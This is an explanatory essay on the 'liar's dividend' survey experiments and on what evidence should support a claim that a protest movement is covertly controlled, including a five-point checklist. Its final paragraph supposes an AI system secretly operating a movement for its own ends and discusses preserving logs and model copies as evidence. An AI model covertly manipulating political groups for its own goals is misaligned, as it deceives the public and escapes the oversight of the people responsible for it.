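Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a politician gains by falsely dismissing a true story as misinformation. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals. Some then saw a response in which the politician falsely denied the story, either by suggesting that nobody could know what was true or by urging supporters to rally against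 opponents.

Both kinds of denial increased support for the politician, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. The denials helped against written reports but did little against video. They did not reduce general trust in the media.

The experiments tested invented responses from politicians to scandals, so they don't show how well the tactic works against protesters. A protest may be easier to dismiss than a scandal, because an outsider can't check thousands of participants and a few of them may really be fake. The difference between text and video may also shrink as people learn how convincing AI video has become.

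### What evidence to require

Finding fake accounts in a movement should barely change anyone's estimate of whether it is controlled. Suppose one large movement in 100 is controlled, and foreign fake accounts turn up in every controlled movement and in half of the genuine ones, because the people who run them look for arguments that are already heated. Finding such accounts would then raise the chance of control from 1 per cent to only about 2 per cent.

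A record of an instruction that the leaders followed even though it went against their own earlier plan would be far more informative. If such a record were 200 times as likely to turn up in a controlled movement as in a genuine one, it would raise the chance that the movement was controlled from 2 per cent to about 80 per cent.

Before anyone calls a movement controlled, they should be able to show all of the following:

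1. **A specific operator.** The link to the movement's leaders rests on more than shared opinions or similar posts.
2. **A means of control.** The operator gave instructions, chose the leaders, or provided money that the group could not do without.
3. **Changed decisions.** The group did what the operator wanted when it would probably have done something else.
4. **Secrecy.** The operator hid its role from the public and from at least some members.
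5. **Independent support.** At least two kinds of evidence agree, such as payments and testimony, and they do not all come from people with the same interest. The group has had a chance to reply.

Someone without enough evidence to prove control can still make a narrower, accurate claim, such as that China-linked accounts posted against data centres or that state informants sat on the NPD's executive committees. A wrong accusation of control can split a real movement, as the FBI knew when it falsely labelled activists as informers. Software that detects coordination can't prove control, because it too often misclassifies committed activists and doesn't show who gave orders.

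If the suspected operator is an AI system acting for its own ends, investigators also have to rule out the possibility that a person gave it the goal. They would need its logs and instructions, its training records, and a copy of the model to test whether it would pursue the same goal again. Developers often replace models within months, so a court would have to order them early on to keep this evidence, probably before anyone knew whether the suspicion was right.
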